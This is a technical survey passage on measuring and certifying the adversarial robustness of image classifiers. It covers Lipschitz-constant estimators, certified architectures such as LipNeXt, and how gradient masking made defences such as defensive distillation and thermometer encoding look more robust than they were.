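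*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduces CLEVER, which estimates the local Lipschitz constant without a guarantee so that it can handle large networks. CLEVER draws batches of random points in a ball around the input, computes the dual norm of the lead's gradient at each point, and keeps the largest value in each batch. By extreme value theory, these maxima should roughly follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit. CLEVER fits this distribution to the maxima and uses its upper limit as the estimated local constant. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, minimized over all rivals and capped at the radius of the ball.

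The estimate can be too high or too low, so a CLEVER score is neither a certificate nor an upper bound on the safe distance. The method can fail on a staircase-shaped function, because nearly every sample may land on a flat step, where the gradient is zero. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) added a second-order score and a way to handle defences that mask gradients with non-differentiable input transformations.

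Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to check the other methods against exact Lipschitz constants on networks with three small hidden layers. One set of networks distinguished MNIST 1s from 7s, and the region was an l∞ ball of radius 0.1. The other set used synthetic data with ten inputs, and the region was the whole unit cube.

| Method | What it gives | Average error, MNIST | Average error, synthetic data | Time, MNIST |
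|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at random points | Lower bound | −42% | −33% | 0.3 s |
| CLEVER | Neither | −37% | +28% | 21 s |
| LipMIP | Exact value | 0 | 0 | 69 s |
| LipLP | Upper bound | +39% | +362% | 0.2 s |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | +114% | +39% | 21 s |
| Product of layer norms | Upper bound | +213% | +997% | under 0.001 s |

An estimate that is 37% too low makes the certified radius about 1.6 times as large as the true constant would give. An estimate that is 213% too high makes it less than a third as large, and on the synthetic data the product of norms makes it about an eleventh as large. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LipSDP and the product of norms, because they bound the global l2 constant while the test used a local constant in another norm.

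These networks had 60 or 70 hidden units, and Jordan and Dimakis don't expect LipMIP to scale to modern image classifiers. The estimates may have larger errors on those classifiers. In their experiments, the estimates moved further from the true constant as training went on.

### Why a large bound does not prove fragility

When a certificate based on an upper bound is tiny, the network may be fragile or the bound may be loose. Huster and colleagues proved that, for some simple functions, no choice of weights makes the product bound tight. Their main example is again |x|. Every ReLU network that computes it has a product bound of at least 2 in l∞.

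The proof follows the slope of the output along a line through the input space. A function's *intrinsic variability* is the total amount by which its slope changes along the line, plus the absolute values of the slopes at the two far ends. A linear function with slope 1 has an intrinsic variability of 2. A linear layer can multiply this quantity by at most the layer's l∞ norm, and a ReLU cannot increase it, so a network with product bound k has an intrinsic variability of at most 2k. The slope of |x| changes by 2 and has absolute value 1 at each end, for a total of 4, so a network that computes |x| must have a k of at least 2.

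The gap between the true constant and the product bound grows with every bend. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine turning points has a true constant of 1, but its score is 20, so its product bound must be at least 10. No finite product bound allows networks to approximate a sine wave to arbitrary accuracy over the whole line. Training a network to have a small product bound therefore discourages functions that bend often, even if they are never steep.

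Huster and colleagues say the limit also holds in l2, but they rely on an inequality between the two matrix norms that fails for the first layer of their example, which has norm 1 in l∞ and √2 in l2. Brau and colleagues cite a separate result that ReLU networks whose layer norms have a product of at most 1 in l2 cannot represent |x| either.

In random networks, the gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant can become very large with depth. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, studied fully connected networks with d inputs, L hidden layers, one output and Gaussian weights on the scale used at initialization. For very wide networks without bias terms, they proved that the l2 constant is about √(d ln(eL)), up to a fixed factor. Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this expression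 by only 1.8. It multiplies the product bound by more than 11,000, because it adds nine square weight matrices, each with a spectral norm of about 2.83.

In these networks, the l2 norm of the gradient at a single input is about √d, which underestimates the global Lipschitz constant only by a factor that grows very slowly with depth. The same is true for l∞ perturbations, but not for l1. For l1 perturbations, the dual norm of the gradient is its largest single derivative, which is only about √(2 ln d) at a typical input. The l1 Lipschitz constant is still about √(d ln(eL)), because at some input one coordinate has a far larger derivative. For d = 3,072, ignoring constants and depth, the largest derivative at a typical input is about 4 and the l1 Lipschitz constant is about 55.

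These results may not describe practical networks well. Training changes the weights, and the proof requires a width that grows like dL⁶, which means billions of units per layer for a network with 3,072 inputs and ten layers.

A network can be robust even when its exact Lipschitz constant is large. The network's output may change fastest far from any realistic input, and the constant, like the margin gradient, depends on the scale of the logits.

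### Whether smooth and accurate classifiers exist

Huster and colleagues also asked whether real data rule out a small constant. Suppose that any two examples with different labels are more than c apart. They constructed a function that equals 1 at each positive example and −1 at each negative one, and moves toward zero at a rate of 2/c as the distance from the nearest example grows. Its Lipschitz constant is 2/c, and it gives the right label within c/2 of every example.

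For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image from another class is at least 4.58 away in l2 and 0.392 away in l∞. A classifier can therefore be provably robust on those images out to half that distance, which is 2.29 in l2 or about 50/255 per pixel in l∞. Attacks on CIFAR-10 commonly use 8/255. But the classifier constructed to show this memorizes the dataset, and Huster and colleagues expect it to generalize poorly.

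Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, extended the argument from a finite set of examples to all possible inputs of each class. If the two classes are at least 2r apart, they define

f(x) = (distance to the negative class − distance to the positive class) / 2r.

On every positive input, the second distance is 0 and the first is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. On every negative input, f is at most −1. Moving the input by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, and no perturbation shorter than r can flip its sign from any of these inputs. The paper presents this as a local constant, but the proof gives a global one.

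A classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust whenever the classes are separated. Such a function is hard to learn because f depends on the distance to every possible cat and dog image, and the training set contains only a sample of them.

Yang and colleagues also compared networks trained in different ways, using a gradient-based search to find the largest ratio of output change to input change near each test image. The networks that were both more accurate and more robust tended to have smaller ratios. Penalizing the gradient at the training images did not produce very small ratios. Adversarial training produced smaller ones, and the smallest came from TRADES, a method that penalizes the difference between a network's outputs at an image and at the worst perturbed version it can find nearby. Because the search can miss the largest ratio, the measured values are lower bounds, which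 can be used to compare networks but not to certify their robustness.

### Networks built to have a small constant

A network can avoid loose bounds if its design makes the product of norms nearly exact. Most such networks use layers with Lipschitz constant 1, so the whole network's constant is at most 1. Orthogonal matrices are especially useful because they preserve the length of every vector. Designers often replace ReLU, which erases some perturbations, with an activation that doesn't, such as sorting pairs of values or taking absolute values. They then train the network to reach a margin of at least √2 ε, which certifies the radius ε after a single run.

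In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built the largest networks of this kind so far. Earlier designs usually computed orthogonal matrices from other, unconstrained parameters, which took considerable computation. LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrices directly, using small steps that approximately preserve orthogonality and a correction after each pass through the data.

LipNeXt also avoids ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves length only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image, and reverses its sign if the entry is −1. LipNeXt therefore mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting a quarter of its channels. Without the shifts, its accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. LipNeXt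 has no attention layers because standard attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet (Lai et al., 2025) on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified accuracy at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

| Network | Parameters | Extra generated images | Unperturbed accuracy | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
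| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The extra training images, from an image generator, affected certified accuracy more than the change of network did. The radii are still small. A perturbation of length 0.14 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each input value by less than one step on the 255-step scale. Even a radius of 0.42 is less than a quarter of the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255, and far below the 2.29 that the distances between classes would allow.

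On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters classified 57.0% of unperturbed images correctly and had a certified correct answer for 41.2% at radius 0.14. For a version trained for a radius of 1, the two figures were 41.0% and 22.4%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier design. In 2019, randomized smoothing had already certified more than 41.2% of images at more than three times the 0.14 radius, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and requires thousands of runs of the network per image.

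An error in computing the constant can invalidate all these guarantees. The usual way to find a spectral norm is the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. It approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in a published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius. Methods that approach the norm from above don't underestimate it when stopped early. Rounding errors are also a concern, including for LipNeXt, which trains with 16-bit numbers.

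### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Network size may also limit how small the constant can be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered functions with p parameters that fit n noisy training examples with d inputs each. They proved that if such a function fits the labels more closely than the noise level, its l2 Lipschitz constant is at least about

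√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the closeness of the fit. With about n parameters, which is roughly enough to fit the data at all, the constant must be at least about √d. A constant near 1 requires about nd parameters.

The proof assumes *isoperimetry*, a property of Gaussian and many other high-dimensional distributions. When inputs have length about 1, this property keeps a function with constant L within about L/√d of its average at nearly all inputs. Suppose the labels are 1 or −1 at random. A fixed function cannot be near 1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others, so the chance that it fits all n labels is at most roughly exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves like about exp(p) separate functions, again ignoring logarithms. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which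 rearranges to the bound above.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound is nearly the best possible. When the examples are far enough apart, a function that places a smooth bump of the right height on each one fits the data with a bounded Lipschitz constant and n(d + 1) parameters.

They acknowledge that applying the law to real images is speculative, because it means replacing the number of pixels with a much smaller *effective dimension* that is hard to measure. For MNIST they estimate that a robust fit needs between 1 million and 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet the estimate is 10 billion to 100 billion, still more than LipNeXt's 2 billion. Certified accuracy does improve with size. On 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues raised it from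 22.9% to 30.0% at radius 1 by going from about 64 million parameters to 1 billion. This agrees with the law but is a weak test of it, because the larger networks were also more accurate on unperturbed images.

Later work weakens the case for such large networks if the data do not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concludes that a number of parameters proportional to n may then be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), one of the bounds that hold for any distribution with bounded support grows only like n^(1/d). For n = 50,000 images with d = 3,072 inputs each, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The same paper reports that Das and colleagues extended the original kind of law from squared error to common classification losses.

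The law applies to the largest gradient anywhere, not the average gradient. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the training data even if its mean squared gradient over the data distribution is exponentially small. A network with too few parameters for a small Lipschitz constant could therefore have a tiny derivative at almost every input.

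## Small gradients that hide nearby errors

A network with a tiny derivative at almost every input can still make errors very close to those inputs, and methods that follow the gradient tend to miss these errors. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term *gradient masking* for defences that leave an attacker without a usable gradient. Such defences often remain vulnerable to perturbations computed on a smoother version of the same model.

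### A staircase in front of a fragile network

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how to remove the gradient of any network. Take a fragile network g and round every input value up to the next of c evenly spaced levels before g receives it:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c  and  f(x) = g(h(x)),

where ceil rounds up to a whole number. Between two levels h is constant, so f is constant too and its derivative is zero. The exceptions are points where some input value lies exactly on a level, and a randomly drawn point has zero probability of being one of them.

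The rounding hardly changes the decisions. With c = 255, it moves each value by less than 1/255 and leaves 8-bit images unchanged. f and g always agree on such images, so any adversarial example for g saved as an 8-bit image also works against f.

With c = 10, a staircase in front of the little network rounds the input (0.97, 0.76) up to (1, 0.8), where the margin is 0.6. The staircase also makes the Jacobian at this input zero. Lowering the first value by 0.07 and raising the second by 0.05 gives (0.90, 0.81), which the staircase rounds up to (0.9, 0.9), a tie. This change has an l∞ size of 0.07. Without the staircase, the nearest tie would be 0.105 away, so the staircase has brought the boundary slightly closer.

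CLEVER relies on randomly sampled gradients, which are all zero here, so it treats f as constant and gives f the best possible score.

CLEVER is only meant for Lipschitz functions, though, and f has jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a narrow ramp. If the ramps take up a fraction q of each step, the staircase has slope 1/q on the ramps and zero elsewhere. This makes f Lipschitz, with a constant at most 1/q times that of g.

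A random point has a nonzero gradient only if at least one of its coordinates is on a ramp. With d inputs, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − q)^d, or about qd when qd is small. In Goodfellow's illustration, the ramps are a fifth as wide as the steps. That is too wide to make the gradient small in a CIFAR-10 network, where about 614 of the 3,072 input values would be on ramps at a random point and the gradient would typically be about 2.2 times as long as that of g. But q can be arbitrarily small. With q = 10⁻¹⁰, there is only about a 3% chance that any of 100,000 random points has a nonzero gradient.

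This problem affects estimates based on samples. A valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant has to cover the ramps, so it would be very large, and the radius it certified would be correct but too close to zero to be useful.

On a real computer, most ramps this narrow would turn back into jumps, because neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart and most ramps would fall between two of them. Goodfellow argues more generally that any non-constant function on a digital computer changes in jumps, so the Lipschitz condition never strictly holds. A tester who knows about a staircase can remove it before measuring, and the later extension of CLEVER handles known transformations of this kind. But CLEVER does not reveal when the gradient has vanished for a reason nobody has noticed.

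### Saturation and defensive distillation

The softmax can hide a gradient without any staircase. In a two-class network, let m be the gap between the two logits. The probability of the leading class is p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and its gradient is

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇m.

The factor p(1 − p) is 1/4 at m = 0 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at m = 20, so the gradient of the probability there is about two billionths of the gradient of the logit gap. The cross-entropy loss has nearly the same problem, because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p. The softmax doesn't move the decision boundary, which is still at m = 0.

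A gradient this small still points in the right direction. FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative, so a smaller gradient does not weaken the attack until the computer rounds the derivatives to zero. With 32-bit numbers, p rounds to exactly 1 at a logit gap of about 17, and software that computes 1 − p by subtraction then returns zero. Software that computes the smaller probability directly returns a nonzero value up to a gap of about 104. Multiplying the little network's logits by 1,000 gives a gap of 600 at (1, 0.8), so both methods return zero there, but the nearest tie is still 0.141 away.

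Defensive distillation, a prominent early defence, had this problem. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposed training a network with its logits divided by a "temperature" T, for example 100, before the softmax. A second network of the same design then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities, also at temperature T, but runs at T = 1 in use. The idea was that training at a high temperature would make the network less sensitive to its input, and that it would stay less sensitive when the temperature was lowered.

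The measurements seemed to support this. At T = 100, the success rate of an attack that changes a limited number of pixels fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The derivatives that the attack relies on had an average size below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. The calculations used 32-bit numbers, whose smallest positive normal value is about 10⁻³⁸, so many of these derivatives had probably been rounded to zero.

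Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found out why. Training at T = 100 tends to make the logits about 100 times larger, which cancels the division by T. The absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. Removing the division after training leaves the softmax saturated. Carlini and Wagner restored the division when calculating gradients and made two smaller changes to the attack. The modified attack then caused 96.4% of MNIST digits to be classified as a chosen wrong digit, changing about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed about 45 pixels. They caution that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

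*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives better estimates of these distances, using attacks that succeeded on every image tested. Distillation increased the average l2 length of a successful perturbation from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The paper calls the benefit marginal. That seems to slightly understate the gain on CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled, but the gain is tiny compared with the reduction in gradients, which shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰. FGSM still failed against distilled networks even when the logits were again divided by T, and this remained unexplained. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant.

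### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each was claimed, without proof, to be robust against an attacker who knows everything about the network except the outcome of any random choices. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, the paper's term for masking that follows from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

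Some of these defences used operations with no useful derivative, as in Goodfellow's staircase. Others added randomness, so a gradient calculated for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. The rest passed the input through a chain of calculations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. The remedies were fairly simple. They were to replace the operation that had no useful derivative with a smooth one when calculating gradients, to average the gradient over many random draws, or to search over a different set of variables.

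*Thermometer encoding* is close to a staircase function. It replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers wanted to make the network less linear because they accepted the argument that near-linearity causes adversarial examples. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding appeared to give 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding for predictions but calculated derivatives through a smooth approximation, and accuracy dropped to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives roughly 50%. The encoding had therefore raised the measured accuracy but made the network less robust, probably because the attack used during training was too weak for the network to learn much from it.

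The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. One, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### How one-step training goes wrong

Adversarial training can also produce masking unintentionally. FGSM training lowers the loss at the point that a single gradient step reaches. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) points out that a flexible network can do this either by removing the nearby errors or by changing its gradient so that the step leads somewhere harmless. The paper found signs of the second. Even networks with no defence could easily classify inputs perturbed with a single gradient step computed on FGSM-trained networks.

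Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that the change can be sudden and named it *catastrophic overfitting*. Their FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 85.2% of unperturbed images correctly but none under PGD at 8/255. Starting each FGSM step from a random point within the radius raised robust accuracy to 44.0%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46.1%, but a step of 16/255 returned it to zero. Seven-step PGD training reached 50.7% but took more than five times as long as FGSM training.

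Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded what happens to the gradient during the collapse. They used a measure called *gradient alignment*, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the loss gradient at a random point within the radius. Within one pass through the training data:

| | Before the collapse | After |
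|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

After the collapse, the gradient at the image is nearly perpendicular to the gradient a short distance away, so a single step no longer finds the errors. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes this as sharp curvature close to the data. That description fits the uneven loss that Qin and colleagues measured after one-step training.

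Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts help because they make the average perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help by making the training perturbations more varied. But cutting the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255, with no randomness, gave 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for random starts. Random starts also stopped working when the radius reached 10/255.

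They reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and only four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplifies pixel noise. On an unperturbed image its outputs were mostly negative, so most of the ReLUs behind it were off and contributed nothing to the gradient. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on. Setting this one filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

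The proposed remedy, GradAlign, penalizes low gradient alignment. The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, so it doesn't directly shrink the gradient. GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every radius tested, up to 32/255, but made FGSM training about three times slower.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse more closely by saving the weights many times during each pass through the data. The main drop in robustness took about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, so testing with that attack alone would have suggested that robustness was improving. The only early warning Pan found was a decline in the cosine between the one-step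 and PGD directions, which started 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Images with small margins tended to fail first.

Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from their running average to their collapsed values. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the way, but robust accuracy fell by about 70% or more. This helps explain why training does not undo the collapse, since the loss provides almost no push back toward the earlier weights. Resetting the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy dropped prevented the collapse in every run of a more elaborate one-step method. It did not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average also drifts.

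The gradients of a collapsed network are not necessarily small. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss along the gradient direction for several kinds of network. The loss rose quickly and stayed high in undefended networks, and rose much less in truly robust ones. In masked networks, it rose sharply very close to the image and then fell, so a full FGSM step goes past the peak and lands where the loss is low. Checking only for small gradients would miss this.

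### More recent defences

Masking can be hard to spot from a network's design. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, traced one case to *label smoothing*, which trains a network to give the correct class a probability somewhat below 1 and share the rest among the other classes. When they combined it with one-step training from large random starts, increasing the smoothing raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from zero to about 75%, an improvement they attribute to masking. The effect was much weaker with ten-step adversarial training.

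Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than the experiment. They argue that label smoothing always shrinks the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, but this is false for confident predictions. When the model gives the correct class a probability of 1, that gradient is zero with ordinary labels and nonzero with smoothed ones.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced gradient masking with ordinary, fully differentiable parts. They put a small image-denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only the denoiser, adversarially, for at most one pass through the data at a very low learning rate. The combined CIFAR-10 network kept the classifier's 91% accuracy on unperturbed images and scored 88% under a 50-step PGD attack. Because the denoiser barely changes the image, they could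 skip it when calculating gradients, and accuracy then fell to zero. The masking is surprising because the denoiser has a shortcut connection from input to output, which designers normally use to help gradients pass through.

The defence called *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* looked more promising. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, collects predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule that limits the influence of any one layer. Perturbations computed on it often looked like the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, re-tested it at 8/255, with these results on CIFAR-10:

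| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed on a version with a simpler combining rule | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% under AutoAttack to about 14% in the re-evaluation. These figures come from only 100 images per dataset, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug of its own, which allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. The defence's author found the bug, and the figures above are corrected.

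### Checking for masked gradients

Most checks for masking compare attacks. An attacker who can use the gradient has more information than one who can't, and a larger radius allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If the attack with the advantage does worse, or hardly better, its gradients are probably not much use. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of this kind, and Gomes added another, a large gap between one-step and many-step attacks. The table lists some checks that exposed masking on CIFAR-10.

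| Check | Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Take many gradient steps | Accuracy collapses compared with one step | FGSM-trained network in Gomes: 73% with one step, 0% with many |
| Search without gradients | More errors than the gradient attack finds | Boytsov and colleagues' denoiser: 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks, 1% under its gradient-free one |
| Transfer perturbations from another network | More errors than a direct attack finds | Thermometer encoding: 80% under the direct attack, 67% under transfer |
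| Increase the radius | Accuracy barely falls | Adversarial Interpolation, a defence tested by Gomes: 73.5% at 8/255, 70% at 16/255 |
| Remove the limit on size | Some images survive | Adversarial Interpolation: 4% still correct |

Athalye and colleagues list two more signs. The first is that a one-step attack finds more errors than a many-step attack, which suggests that the many-step attack got stuck. The second is that random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses. Such errors would be strong evidence, but finding none means little because random directions very rarely lead to nearby errors.

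Plotting the loss along a line or across a plane can show what is wrong. Zhang and colleagues plotted it in two directions, one of them toward a known adversarial example, and found a surface covered in spikes. The surface became much smoother when they fixed the random noise, so they concluded that averaging over the noise would help. They also used a test that Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed for checking whether an attack is strong enough. In this test, researchers retrain the network's last layer so that every test image has an error within the radius, then run the original evaluation's attack. The attack should succeed on every image, but it succeeded on only 60%.

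A network can pass the usual checks for gradient masking and still mask its gradients. Athalye and colleagues said that their list of five signs might not cover every case, but many later papers treated it as sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give a counterexample called Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes with changes of up to 4/255, the noise raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below the 50.9% measured without the noise. The network was still fairly robust because of its adversarial training, but the apparent gain from the noise came from masking. They recommend adding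 averaged gradients to the checks, and say that even this may not catch everything.

Gradient-free attacks can also miss nearby errors. Adversarial Interpolation kept 73% accuracy under the gradient-free attack that Gomes used, almost the same as under PGD, but only 39% under AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues modified their own defence to pick one of three networks at random for each prediction. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient-free attack from 1% for a single network to 74%, but an attack that skipped the denoisers still reduced accuracy to 3%. With adversarially trained classifiers behind the denoisers, a similar random ensemble had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under perturbations transferred from the classifiers alone.

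A certificate avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on an attack finding the errors. Wong and colleagues used an exact solver to check a small FGSM-trained MNIST network at an l∞ radius of 0.1. The network's accuracy was 97.5% under a PGD attack, and the solver proved that it was at least 96.8% under any attack within that radius, so masking can't have hidden errors on more than 1% of the images. At a radius of 0.3, the solver could not finish in a reasonable time.

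## Averages over test data and the points they miss

A certificate covers one input at a time. To compare whole networks, researchers usually average the size of the derivative over a test set. This average can be low even if the derivative is very large at a few test inputs, or at points close to every test input.

### Two networks with the same mean

Suppose the gradient of a network's margin has norm 0.1 at 99% of inputs and 100 at the other 1%. The mean norm is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 100, or about 1.1, and the steep 1% of inputs contribute about 91% of it. This mean is about 11 times too high for most inputs and 91 times too low for the rest. The median is 0.1, and would still be 0.1 if 49% of inputs were steep. The maximum is 100, which shows that at least one input is steep but not how many are.

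A second network has the same mean, but its gradient norm is 1.1 at every input. The table compares the two networks, assuming that both are linear over the perturbation and that every margin is 1. The distance to a tie is then 1 divided by the gradient norm.

| | Norm 0.1 at 99% of inputs, 100 at 1% | Norm 1.1 at every input |
|---|---|---|
| Mean norm | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Median norm | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Root-mean-square norm | 10 | 1.1 |
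| Maximum norm | 100 | 1.1 |
| Decisions that a perturbation of length 0.05 can change | 1% | 0% |
| Decisions that a perturbation of length 5 can change | 1% | 100% |

The first network is more fragile under short perturbations and the second under long ones, so the mean doesn't show which is more robust.

The mean derivative norm limits how common steep inputs can be. If the mean over all inputs is 1.1, at most 1.1% of inputs can have a derivative norm of 100 or more, because a larger share would push the mean higher. With a mean of 0.1, one input in a thousand could still be that steep.

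In practice, the mean comes from a sample. If only one input in 100,000 is steep, a test set of 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the measured mean, median and maximum are all 0.1. Finding no steep input among 10,000 shows, with 95% confidence, only that at most about 0.03% of inputs are steep. That limit may be good enough for a camera that receives inputs at random, but it is much less reassuring if someone can search for a steep input and submit it on purpose.

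### Thousands of networks and their test accuracy

Averaged derivatives have a better record of predicting accuracy on new data. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained more than 335,000 fully connected networks, with 2 to 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer, on small colour photographs. They also varied the activation function, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and initial weight scale. For each network, they averaged the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities over the test images.

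They compared the mean Jacobian norm with the *generalization gap*, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. The main comparison used only networks that fit the training data perfectly, or almost perfectly for CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. It included 2,160 networks for CIFAR-10 and 2,097 for CIFAR-100. At 100% training accuracy, the gap equals the error rate on test images. Networks with a lower mean Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller gap, and a smaller experiment showed the same pattern on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images.

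Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single choice. The generalization gap was smaller with correct labels than with random ones, with ReLUs than with a saturating activation, and with small batches than with full-batch training. Adding shifted and mirrored copies of the training images also reduced the gap. Each of these changes also lowered the Jacobian norm. The number of linear regions crossed along a path near the data was a worse guide to generalization, because it depended heavily on the number of neurons.

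They suggest that low sensitivity helps because small changes to a natural image rarely change its class. They warn against assuming that it also helps in tasks such as weather forecasting.

The paper's results describe "average-case sensitivity", not the worst perturbation. It contrasts this with research on adversarial examples, which looks at "highly specific perturbations". Its measure averages over test images and, through the Frobenius norm, over directions. Averaging over directions can hide much higher sensitivity in some of them. In the trained image encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured, the response predicted from the Jacobian is about 130 to 220 times larger in the most sensitive direction than in a random one.

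### Confident mistakes

Novak and colleagues then asked whether the Jacobian norm at a single test image predicts the loss on that image. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

The softmax saturates on confident mistakes as well as on confident correct predictions. The gradient of q, the probability of the correct class, scales roughly with q(1 − q). This factor is 0.25 for an undecided prediction (q = 0.5) and 0.0099 for a confident correct one (q = 0.99). For a confident mistake with q = 10⁻⁶, it is about 10⁻⁶, nearly 10,000 times smaller than for the correct prediction.

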